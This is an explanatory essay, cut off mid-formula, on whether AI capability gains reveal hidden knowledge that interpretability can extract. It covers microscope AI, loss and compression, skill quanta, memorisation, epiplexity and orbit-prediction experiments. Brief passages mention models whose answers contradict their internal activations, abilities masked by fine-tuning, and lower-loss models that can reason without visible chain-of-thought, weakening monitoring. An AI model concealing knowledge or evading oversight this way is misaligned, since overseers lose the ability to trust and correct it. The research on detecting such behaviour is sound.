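# Do capability gains imply hidden knowledge that interpretability can recover?

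## The argument and the terms it uses

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and much of what the protein does in a cell depends on that shape. No biologist can tell the shape by reading the sequence. Neural networks can predict it well, but the predictions don't come with an explanation of what in the sequence led to them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that the patterns such models predict in DNA and protein data are often hard for people to understand and bring no biological insight.

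Many researchers conclude that such a network holds knowledge that people lack, and that people could get at it by studying the network's insides. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, put the thought with some care: an AI system that outperforms the tools people have designed for a scientific field probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

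1. The model's performance improved: it predicts, plays or diagnoses better than an earlier model did, or better than people do.
2. So the model learned something that the earlier model, or the people, lack.
3. So the model contains a representation of that something.
4. So interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, can recover it in a form people can use.

The first line is a measurement. The other three are inferences, and each can be false even when the line above it is true. Take the claim that the model learned something. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them up for the camera. What such a model learned improves its score, but it concerns photographs of fish and would not interest a zoologist. The same review notes that a language model one-hundredth the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of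 2020, beats people at guessing the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The small model's advantage may be a vast stock of minor facts about which words tend to follow which. It is unclear that anyone would call those facts a discovery, even if they were all written out.

### Networks, training and what interpretability looks for

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. A sentence, a picture or a protein sequence goes in as a list of numbers. Each unit of the network, or neuron, multiplies the numbers that reach it by *weights*, adds up the products and passes on a result, in a typical case

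a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable constant. The results, the a's, are the network's *activations*. Once training is over the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Whatever the network has kept from its training therefore lies in the weights, and the activations show what those weights do with the input at hand.

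*Training* is the search for good weights. A program starts from random values, gives the network some examples, compares the outputs with the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times with new examples. For a language model, the right answer is the next token of some existing text, and the error, averaged over tokens, is the *loss*. The loss is higher when the model gave the right tokens lower probability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor on a very large body of data (a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits). No person decides what a particular weight should encode. Amodei reports that Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability and a co-founder of Anthropic, likes to say that such systems are grown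 more than they are built.

The early, general stages of this process produce a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Microsoft AI (2026), describing its model MAI-Thinking-1, says these stages provide "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but leave the model's behavior unspecified. Developers then determine that behavior through further training, called *fine-tuning*.

Interpretability works backwards from a network's weights and activations "to explain the behavior of deep neural networks", as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) puts it. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from a company that builds interpretability tools, emphasizes that researchers can inspect all of these weights and activations and repeat any experiment on them as often as they like, which no biologist can do with a cell. This is an advantage,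 but it supports the third line of the argument only in a limited sense. Everything a network does follows from its weights, so whatever it learned is somewhere in them, but it may not sit in one place, or in a few, where someone could pick it out from billions of other numbers.

Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches to interpretability. In *reverse engineering*, researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. In *concept-based interpretability*, they start with a concept they already have and search for the parts of the network that correspond to it. The choice matters for recovering hidden knowledge because the second approach can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of.

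Reverse engineering has produced at least one clear result on a small scale. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. They found that the network used a Fourier transform, which turns numbers into waves. They learned this only by taking the network apart, because its correct answers were also consistent with the adding and carrying that schoolchildren do. It helped greatly that modular addition was already well understood, both what the right answers are and why they are right.

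The definition of success also matters. For Sharkey and colleagues, people understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve some other practical goal with it. A researcher could meet that standard for a protein network, predicting its outputs and its mistakes, and still be unable to tell a biologist anything new about proteins. Orgad and colleagues set a stricter test, under which a finding is useful only if it led someone to make a decision outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made. They worry that much of the field's work fails this test. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8 percent of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for offering too little that anyone could act on.

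### Three senses of latent knowledge

Latent knowledge, broadly, is information that a model has learned and can use but that nobody has put into human-readable form. The term covers three different situations.

*Unstated knowledge* is knowledge that a model's internals show it has but that its answers do not express. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model answers "Austin" without mentioning Texas. Amodei recounts how Anthropic's researchers traced the intermediate steps. A pattern of activations representing Dallas triggers one representing Texas, which combines with the pattern for "capital" to produce "Austin". This case is mild, since the model would name Texas if asked. AI safety researchers care more about models whose answers contradict what their activations show.

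An *unelicited ability* is something a model can do only after suitable prompting or further training. According to two studies that Sharkey and colleagues cite, fine-tuning can mask abilities that the base model had, and simple changes to the model bring them back. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned model might well conclude that it never had them.

*Knowledge new to people* is knowledge that a model uses successfully but no human expert yet has. Sharkey and colleagues mean this kind when they list extracting latent knowledge among their field's goals, since they want it to help people "better model the world". In one of their examples, a 2022 study, Cooper and colleagues analysed an image network that predicts which proteins immune cells produce, and found features of the cells' form that nobody had known were predictive. In another, researchers taught grandmasters chess concepts from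 the program AlphaZero.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for another, and often no evidence. The Dallas experiment shows that researchers can read an intermediate step for which they already had a word. Researchers can recover a masked ability with a better prompt or some more training, without examining the model's internals or learning anything about the mechanism. A protein network outputs its best estimate of the structure every time, so there is no withheld answer to recover, and it produces no prose, so researchers can't prompt it for an explanation. A method that detects when a language model is concealing a fact could therefore work very well and still be useless to a biologist studying a protein network.

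The three also differ in how researchers can check a result. With unstated knowledge, they usually know the fact in advance and can score a method against it. With an unelicited ability, they can count correct answers. With knowledge new to people, there is no answer key, so they have to test the supposed discovery on the cells or the chessboard.

### From a font tool to "microscope AI"

A model can display its knowledge in everything it produces while the knowledge stays unread. The clearest illustration comes from the essay that did most to prepare the proposal to recover such knowledge, Carter and Nielsen's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017). It describes a tool built on a network that had trained on more than 50,000 fonts. An image of a single character, at 64 by 64 pixels, takes 4,096 numbers to write down; the network had to reproduce it from only 40.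 To get a command for "make this bolder", Carter and Nielsen averaged the 40-number descriptions (z) of some bold fonts, did the same for some fonts that were not bold, and subtracted:

v = mean(z of bold fonts) − mean(z of non-bold fonts).

Adding a little of v to the description of any other font makes that font bolder. In a capital A, the network lowers the crossbar and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, as professional designers do. This keeps the enclosed space at the top open and the letter legible, whereas a program that only thickened every stroke would soon fill that space. Nobody programmed this rule, and Carter and Nielsen concede that it is "merely implicit in the model". The tool produces visible examples of the rule but no statement of it. Carter and Nielsen could put the rule into words because typographers already had the words. A viewer without that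 background might infer a different rule from the letters, or none.

The essay also gives a reason to believe that a model that performs well has learned something general. With 40 numbers in place of 4,096, the network has to find what fonts have in common, and it can then draw fonts that were not among its examples. Carter and Nielsen compare this with physics, where researchers describe some 10²³ molecules with a few variables such as temperature and pressure. In 1924, this approach led physicists to predict a new phase of matter, the Bose–Einstein condensate. Carter and Nielsen suggest that a strong enough model trained on paintings from before cubism might contain the makings of cubism, though they think this was beyond the models of their day. They also acknowledge that many of the tool's fonts lack the tail on the capital Q, and that compression picks up accidents of the data set along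 with general patterns. In some models of faces, the direction that adds a smile also makes the face more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs.

Olah, then at OpenAI, turned this hope into a proposal, which his colleague Nick Cammarata named *microscope AI*. Evan Hubinger published the first account of it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), warning that it was an interpretation of Olah's beliefs. The proposal responded to the worry that AI systems which act in the world on their own are dangerous. A developer could instead train a model purely to predict, study its insides, and let people act on what they learned there. Olah's example was Google Translate, which people ordinarily use for its translations. A microscope would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge behind those translations.

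Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) reduces the plan to two steps. The first is to train a predictive model on data you want to understand, while checking that it does no optimisation, meaning that it does not search for actions that serve some goal. The second is to use what the model learned about the data to guide human decisions. Hubinger doubts that the check has a clear meaning, because a model good enough to answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" seems to need some optimisation to produce the answer. The overview also separates two questions of cost that the four-step argument runs together, which are whether powerful predictors are worth training and whether extracting what they have learned is affordable. Hubinger judged, on the evidence of the 2019 language model GPT-2, that they would be worth training, and left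 the second question open.

Hubinger reports that Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act, and that he had a theory of how hard they would be to use. According to this theory, very simple models are easy to interpret, but somewhat larger ones are messy because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need. Stronger models become clearer again, up to about human level, after which their concepts remain crisp but grow "alien". If this is right, interpretability gets harder at the point where models begin to contain knowledge that is new to people.

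*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) bears on the easier part of that curve. Its working hypothesis is that the neurons of modern networks are mostly legible as they stand. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of the units examined had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata began at OpenAI had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, on a different model and with weaker tools. Cammarata stresses that the exact figures depend on where the thresholds are set. The results are encouraging for concepts that have names, such as the *Titanic*, for which the essay describes a neuron. But an auditor calls a neuron legible after recognising what it responds to, so a neuron for something that no person has a concept of would presumably be left unexplained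 or mislabelled.

The idea has since moved from safety towards science. Goodfire wants to extract from scientific models "frameworks that may transcend current human understanding", and points to Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, whose activations reveal where a species belongs on the tree of life. Biologists already had that tree, so the result shows that the model's internals can match known science, while extracting new science is still a hope. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neural networks can pick up non-linear patterns in huge, mixed data sets where ordinary statistical methods cannot. They add that few scientists could learn from a network's internals today, because recognising an important new pattern takes skill in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself.

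With this change of purpose, interpretability can succeed by recovering less knowledge. The original plan was to use the recovered knowledge instead of deploying the AI system, so people would have needed most of what made the system useful. A scientist who keeps using the network for its predictions can be satisfied with a single finding that holds up.

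## What better prediction shows a model has learned

The usual evidence that a new language model has learned something its predecessor had not is a lower loss. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave, in advance, to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs 0.69, and one in a thousand costs 6.9. Do the same for the other tokens and average. This average goes by two names, *cross-entropy loss* and *log-perplexity*, and its exponential is the *perplexity*. A log-perplexity of 0.91 is a perplexity of about 2.5, as if the model were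 choosing each time among two and a half equally likely tokens. Raschka uses natural logarithms, which makes the unit the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Prediction as compression

The loss also determines how small the model can compress a text. Suppose a sender and a receiver both run the model on the text so far. The sender then has to transmit only enough bits to identify the next token given the model's predictions, which is one bit for a token with probability one half and about ten bits for a token with probability one in a thousand. Arithmetic coding encodes the whole text this way with almost no waste, so the length of the compressed file is almost exactly the model's total loss on the text, measured in bits.

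Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested how well the open Qwen3 models compress news articles from 2026. The articles came out a year after the models' weights, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The standard program gzip compressed the articles to 3.03 bits per byte, and a newer program, zstd, to 2.47. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 600 million parameters (adjustable numbers), reached 0.80, and a model with 14 billion reached 0.60. Since the models could not have recited the articles, they must have learned regularities from other text that also hold in these articles.

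But the receiver also needs the model. Even in a compact format, the smallest one takes up 600 megabytes, and Greene was using it to send one megabyte of news. Counting the weights raises his result from 0.80 to 4,801 bits per byte, and he extrapolates that the model would beat zstd only on texts longer than about 2.88 gigabytes. The loss measures only the surprise that remains, so an account of how much a model has learned also needs the size of the model that removed the rest.

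### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that had been kept out of their training. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major mathematics. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the series of 13 models, leaving out an internal one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the fall at about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and at 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

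The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token is a difference of 0.15 nats, or 0.22 bits. Over a million tokens of code, that adds up to about 216,000 bits, or 27 kilobytes. The compressed code would take up 164 kilobytes with GPT-4 as the compressor and 137 with the newer model.

The newer model has therefore learned something about this kind of code that GPT-4 had not. But the 27 kilobytes don't measure how much it learned, because the saving recurs with every further million tokens, and a single general rule could produce it just as well as a hundred thousand small facts. The number doesn't measure importance either. An insight that saves 10 nats on one token in a million lowers the average loss by 0.00001 nats, while a formatting habit that saves a tenth of a nat on every tenth token lowers it by 0.01, a thousand times as much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked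 of OpenAI's chart that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis".

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects that remark and several doubts about the data. One concerns the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits the same file into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the file no worse. If OpenAI made no correction, the slow stretch of the curve probably understates the real improvement. The tokenizer seems less likely to explain the bend in 2026, since it changed in 2024. Measuring bits per byte, as Greene does, would settle the matter.

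The held-out sample is also small, as OpenAI concedes, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Ord also objects that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they would improve on a test made of code even if they had improved at nothing else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this from other models. It measured the base models of 19 openly available reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three sets of scores correlated strongly. That makes a pure code effect less likely in OpenAI's models too, though they were not in the sample.

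Even a real acceleration may reflect a company's schedule more than what its models have learned. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then solved its problems, so the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived at once. gw doesn't claim to know this, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

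### Many small skills

What might a model have learned when its loss falls? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the answer is a list. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, or *quanta*: a fact, a small algorithm, a rule such as how to continue a numbered sequence. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it acquires the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose that the k-th quantum matters for a fraction pₖ of all tokens, where

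pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1),

and that acquiring it lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. The network still pays the higher price wherever it lacks the quantum it needs. Adding up the frequencies of all the quanta beyond the first n gives

L(n) ≈ a + C × n^−α,

with C a constant. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, then n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the loss falls smoothly towards a floor as models get bigger. Researchers do observe a curve of this form.

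To show that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task out of 500 subtasks, some of which came up much more often than others. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits, out of a hundred, was odd or even. As the networks grew, the overall loss declined smoothly, but the loss on any one subtask stayed flat and then dropped abruptly. Networks can therefore learn individual skills abruptly even when their average loss falls smoothly.

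The results for language models were less clear. The same researchers recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for seven Pythia models, ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary. They measured α at 0.083 after leaving out the largest model, which did not fit the trend. The loss was near zero on most tokens, and the average came mainly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits each. Some tokens became easy to predict abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. Either several quanta contribute to predicting each of those tokens, or the learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say the assumption that everything is discrete is probably their riskiest.

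They also looked for the quanta. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they computed which way each token would push the model's weights in training, and grouped the tokens that pushed in similar directions. Many groups made sense, including one made up of number sequences that go up by one. Most groups contained instances of the same next token, though usually for a common reason. Group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

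Later work has kept this picture but changed its details. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts the effect of adding parameters about right but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. An alternative in which skills are learned one after another, like falling dominoes, seems to match published results better on that point. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the argument to cases where text is scarce. Repeating the same corpus supplies no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much fresh text there is.

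The value of α strongly affects how hard it would be to read out what a better model has learned. With α at 0.083, halving the remaining reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta. On this account, a modest fall in the loss of an already good model means a vast number of new quanta, each rarely useful. Michaud and colleagues conclude, hopefully, that understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta and perhaps rewriting them as something like code. But the list would be extremely long, and its parts might not add up to the network's performance. A biologist would also want to know which few entries to read, and could not identify them by how often the model uses them.

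### How much a model can memorise

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) distinguishes *unintended memorisation*, information about a specific data set, from *generalisation*, information about the process that generated the data. To isolate memorisation, the researchers trained models on random strings. These contain nothing general to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have stored them. As the researchers increased the amount of random data, the amount stored rose until it reached a ceiling proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models.

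On real text, models memorised until this capacity was full. Beyond that point, memorisation of particular texts declined as the models began to generalise.

The figure depends on what the model is trained to store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on biographies of invented people and counted the facts the models could recall. They found about 2 bits per parameter, provided training repeated each fact often enough. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead of random strings and measured about 0.8 bits per parameter. The highest of these results is more than four times the lowest, so none of them is a universal constant.

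Even the highest figure is small compared with the training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the Pythia model with 6.4 billion parameters could hold about 23 billion bits. It trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so that is less than a tenth of a bit per token. A model of that size can't be a copy of its training text, and most of what lowers its loss has to be useful in many places. This supports the second line of the argument, that better performance reflects something learned. But what is useful in many places includes spelling and the conventions of a programming language as well as the laws of physics, and 23 billion bits can also hold plenty of trivia about texts that many websites repeat.

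Testing on held-out data only partly separates memorisation from more general learning. OpenAI's models cannot have recited code they never saw, but if their training data included similar files, they could still have benefited from memorising names or standard passages that recur across OpenAI's code. A better score on unseen text shows that what a model learned applies to text of that kind, but not how much more widely it applies.

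### Learnable structure

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and researchers later taught chess grandmasters concepts drawn from it. A short program can specify both the rules and the learning method, and anyone with unlimited time could run that program to obtain the trained network. Classical information theory therefore implies that the network contains hardly any more information than the program. Yet the network's weights take up megabytes and support superhuman play.

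Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to the words "unlimited time". Their remedy is to measure information for an observer with a fixed computing budget, T. Among all programs P that run within the budget and assign probabilities to the data X, take the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the expected length of the data once the program has compressed it. This is Greene's bill for the weights and the file together. The first part, |P*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the structure that such an observer can extract. The second part is what still looks random to that observer. A list of random passwords has almost no epiplexity, however long it is, because no program of any length helps to predict it.

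Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the epiplexity from a training run. If sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them in step on each batch of data as it arrives, the sender never has to transmit the weights. The total number of bits needed to send the data is then the area under the loss curve. Subtracting the bits needed to send the same data with the finished network leaves a remainder that approximates the information that went into the weights. For example, if the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits per token to 1 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area above the final loss is a triangle of one million bits, so the network absorbed about 125 kilobytes of structure. Finzi and colleagues call this method a heuristic. It usually gives a figure several times larger than their more rigorous method,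 although the two mostly rank data sets in the same order.

One set of experiments used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next color from its current color and those of its two neighbors. Language models had to predict the row after 48 steps from a random start. With rule 15, which yields a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly and needed to learn very little. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity, or learnable structure, was by far the highest of the three, even though rule 15 had the lowest loss.

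The same thing can happen with a single body of data. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games from the website Lichess in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the position first. Working out the position from the moves only requires applying each move in turn, while guessing the moves from the position requires inferring how the game might have reached it. The harder format left the models with higher loss and higher epiplexity, although the gap vanished when the computing budget was small. Finzi and colleagues think the extra structure is a richer representation of the board, which is plausible, but epiplexity measures only how much structure a model has learned, not what that structure represents.

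A lower loss on a fixed test shows that one model has learned something another lacks, but comparing losses across different data is weak evidence of which model learned more. A model may also learn a lot of structure without learning the structure a scientist wants, since a network can predict well without representing the mechanism that produced its data. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

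### Better results from the same knowledge

Many capability gains do not consist of a fall in loss, and some require no change to the weights. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built shortly before AlphaZero, is an example. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then explores promising continuations, running the network at each new position. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, David Silver and colleagues (2017) rated the complete program at 5,185 on the Elo scale and the same network without search at 3,055. By the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind can expect to win about one game in 200,000.

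All of that 2,130-point difference comes from computation during the game. Someone who studied the network for the knowledge behind it would find at most the judgments that the search combines. But AlphaGo Zero's training used search results as the right answers for the network, so part of what the search discovered ended up in the weights.

Language models improve in a comparable way when they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's models provide something close to a natural experiment. As Mowshowitz points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar base-model losses even though they were released almost three years apart, so the company's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training (everything developers do to a model after the base stage) and from the shift to reasoning. Yet progress across the field sped up during those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities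 progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise about 90 percent faster. This was roughly when reasoning models were introduced. A companion study, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and also attributes it to reasoning models.

The two kinds of measure diverged again in 2026, but this time OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend while Epoch's index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

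Ivanov tried to estimate the share of progress that loss doesn't capture. Using the 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52 percent of the overall rate, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. The formula fits well, but the sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

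The 52 percent includes progress from new knowledge, because it covers everything that happens after the base stage, and some of that is learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Among other things, that stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Loss can also miss ability for more trivial reasons. Ivanov imagines a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be as capable as you like.

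Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a model or only brings out existing ones. Raschka takes the second view, writing that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. The best-known evidence for that view comes from Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models a set number of attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had dozens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good solutions more likely without adding any that the base model couldn't already produce.

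Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied the same year that a base model given hundreds of attempts sometimes reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only correct answers reached through sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead on competition mathematics. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer than was usual at the time and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model could solve some puzzles that its base model could not solve even with many attempts.

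These results are less contradictory than they look. Yue and colleagues studied particular training runs, and a longer run on other tasks can have a different outcome. Repeated sampling is also a weak test of what the base model could already do, because a model that assigns some probability to every possible text will produce any given proof after enough attempts. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one attempt in a thousand to one in two, that is arguably a new ability for practical purposes, even if every step of the solution was available before.

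Where to look for hidden knowledge depends on whether a capability gain came from reinforcement learning or better pretraining. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out capabilities that were already there, the base model contains whatever an interpretability researcher hopes to extract from its successor, and comparing the two will mainly show changes in what the model tends to do. If it adds something new, the base model's loss doesn't reflect it. Gains from better pretraining are a more promising place to search. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence that models with lower base losses can do more without writing their reasoning down. The intermediate steps then exist only as activations, whereas a model that reasons at length leaves at least some of its steps in text that people can read without interpretability.

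## Accurate models that lack the expected structure

Johannes Kepler's laws, which describe orbits as ellipses, predicted the positions of planets long before anyone knew why planets move as they do. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also covers tides and falling stones. People who hope to recover knowledge from a predictive model usually have something like Newton's law in mind, a short principle from which the predictions follow. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on planetary orbits to test whether learning to predict accurately would lead it to learn such a principle.

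### Orbits without a law of gravity

A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets obeying Newton's laws. Each simulation recorded positions at regular intervals as a sequence of tokens, and the transformer learned to predict the next token. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Compared with a baseline that left the planet where it was, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

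By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on the eight planets of our own solar system, this time to output the force on each planet. They supplied the true force at 1 percent of the positions and had the network fill in the rest. It did so poorly. Unknown masses can't explain this, because the researchers had scaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1. What remains depends only on where the planet is relative to the sun, and both positions were in the input.

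A second test covered the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. The researchers ran symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions. It returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. As a control, they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. This time the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

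The network was at a disadvantage because, unlike the control, it had to infer the masses from the motion. The mass of a sun can be inferred from the speed of its planets, but a light planet's own mass has no detectable effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by showing the network two true forces from every test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which visibly pull on each other. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

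### The inductive bias probe

A model might fail to predict forces for some reason peculiar to forces, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. It relies on *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise in terms of masses, positions and velocities, whatever new task it receives. The *inductive bias probe* checks this in five steps:

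1. Choose the world model to test for, and define the state φ(x) that it assigns to each input x. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities.
2. Generate many small data sets in which the right answer depends on the state and on nothing else. For orbits there were 100 data sets of 100 examples, each with its own randomly chosen function of the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each data set.
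4. Run all the copies on the same new inputs, and check whether inputs with similar states receive similar answers.
5. Repeat the exercise with a learner that has direct access to the true state, and use its results as the standard.

If there are finitely many states and every answer is 0 or 1, two numbers summarise the result:

R = P(same answer | same state)

D = 1 − P(same answer | different states).

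Two orders of moves in a board game can lead to the same position, and a model that generalises from positions should give both the same answer. R measures whether it does. A model that answered 1 to everything would have a perfect R, so the probe also needs D. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 means an uninformative model and 1 a perfect one.

The orbit network did badly, as its copies gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. Transformers also struggled with a much easier task, tracking a marker that moves left or right along a line of five positions. Their predictions were always legal, but they scored 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary of the sequence forward, also made only legal predictions and scored 0.78 and 0.92.

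The probe also has weaknesses. It measures how a model learns a new task, which is only indirect evidence of what the model's activations contain. Vafa and colleagues consider this a strength, since information that researchers can read from activations may play no part in the model's behavior. But their results for the board game Othello show that the probe can fail to detect a lot of what a model has learned. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. When both then learned to report which color had more pieces on the board, the model trained on games was right 96 percent of the time and the other 75 percent, so the games had clearly taught it something useful about the board.

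Part of the explanation is that the models tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. Predicting legal moves doesn't require telling such boards apart. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't generalise from the expected state, but much weaker evidence that it has learned nothing about that state. The probe also can't be used to search for an unknown law, because someone has to supply the world model first.

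### Changes that bring out the law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the inside of the original orbit network and found a more basic fault in how it represented space. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins along an axis. Each bin had its own token, and every token started training with a random list of numbers, so the network began with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Even after the network had trained on 20 billion tokens, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can hardly compute distances, let alone an inverse-square law.

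Liu and colleagues gave new networks continuous coordinates instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use. For a short time step Δt, Newtonian motion satisfies approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

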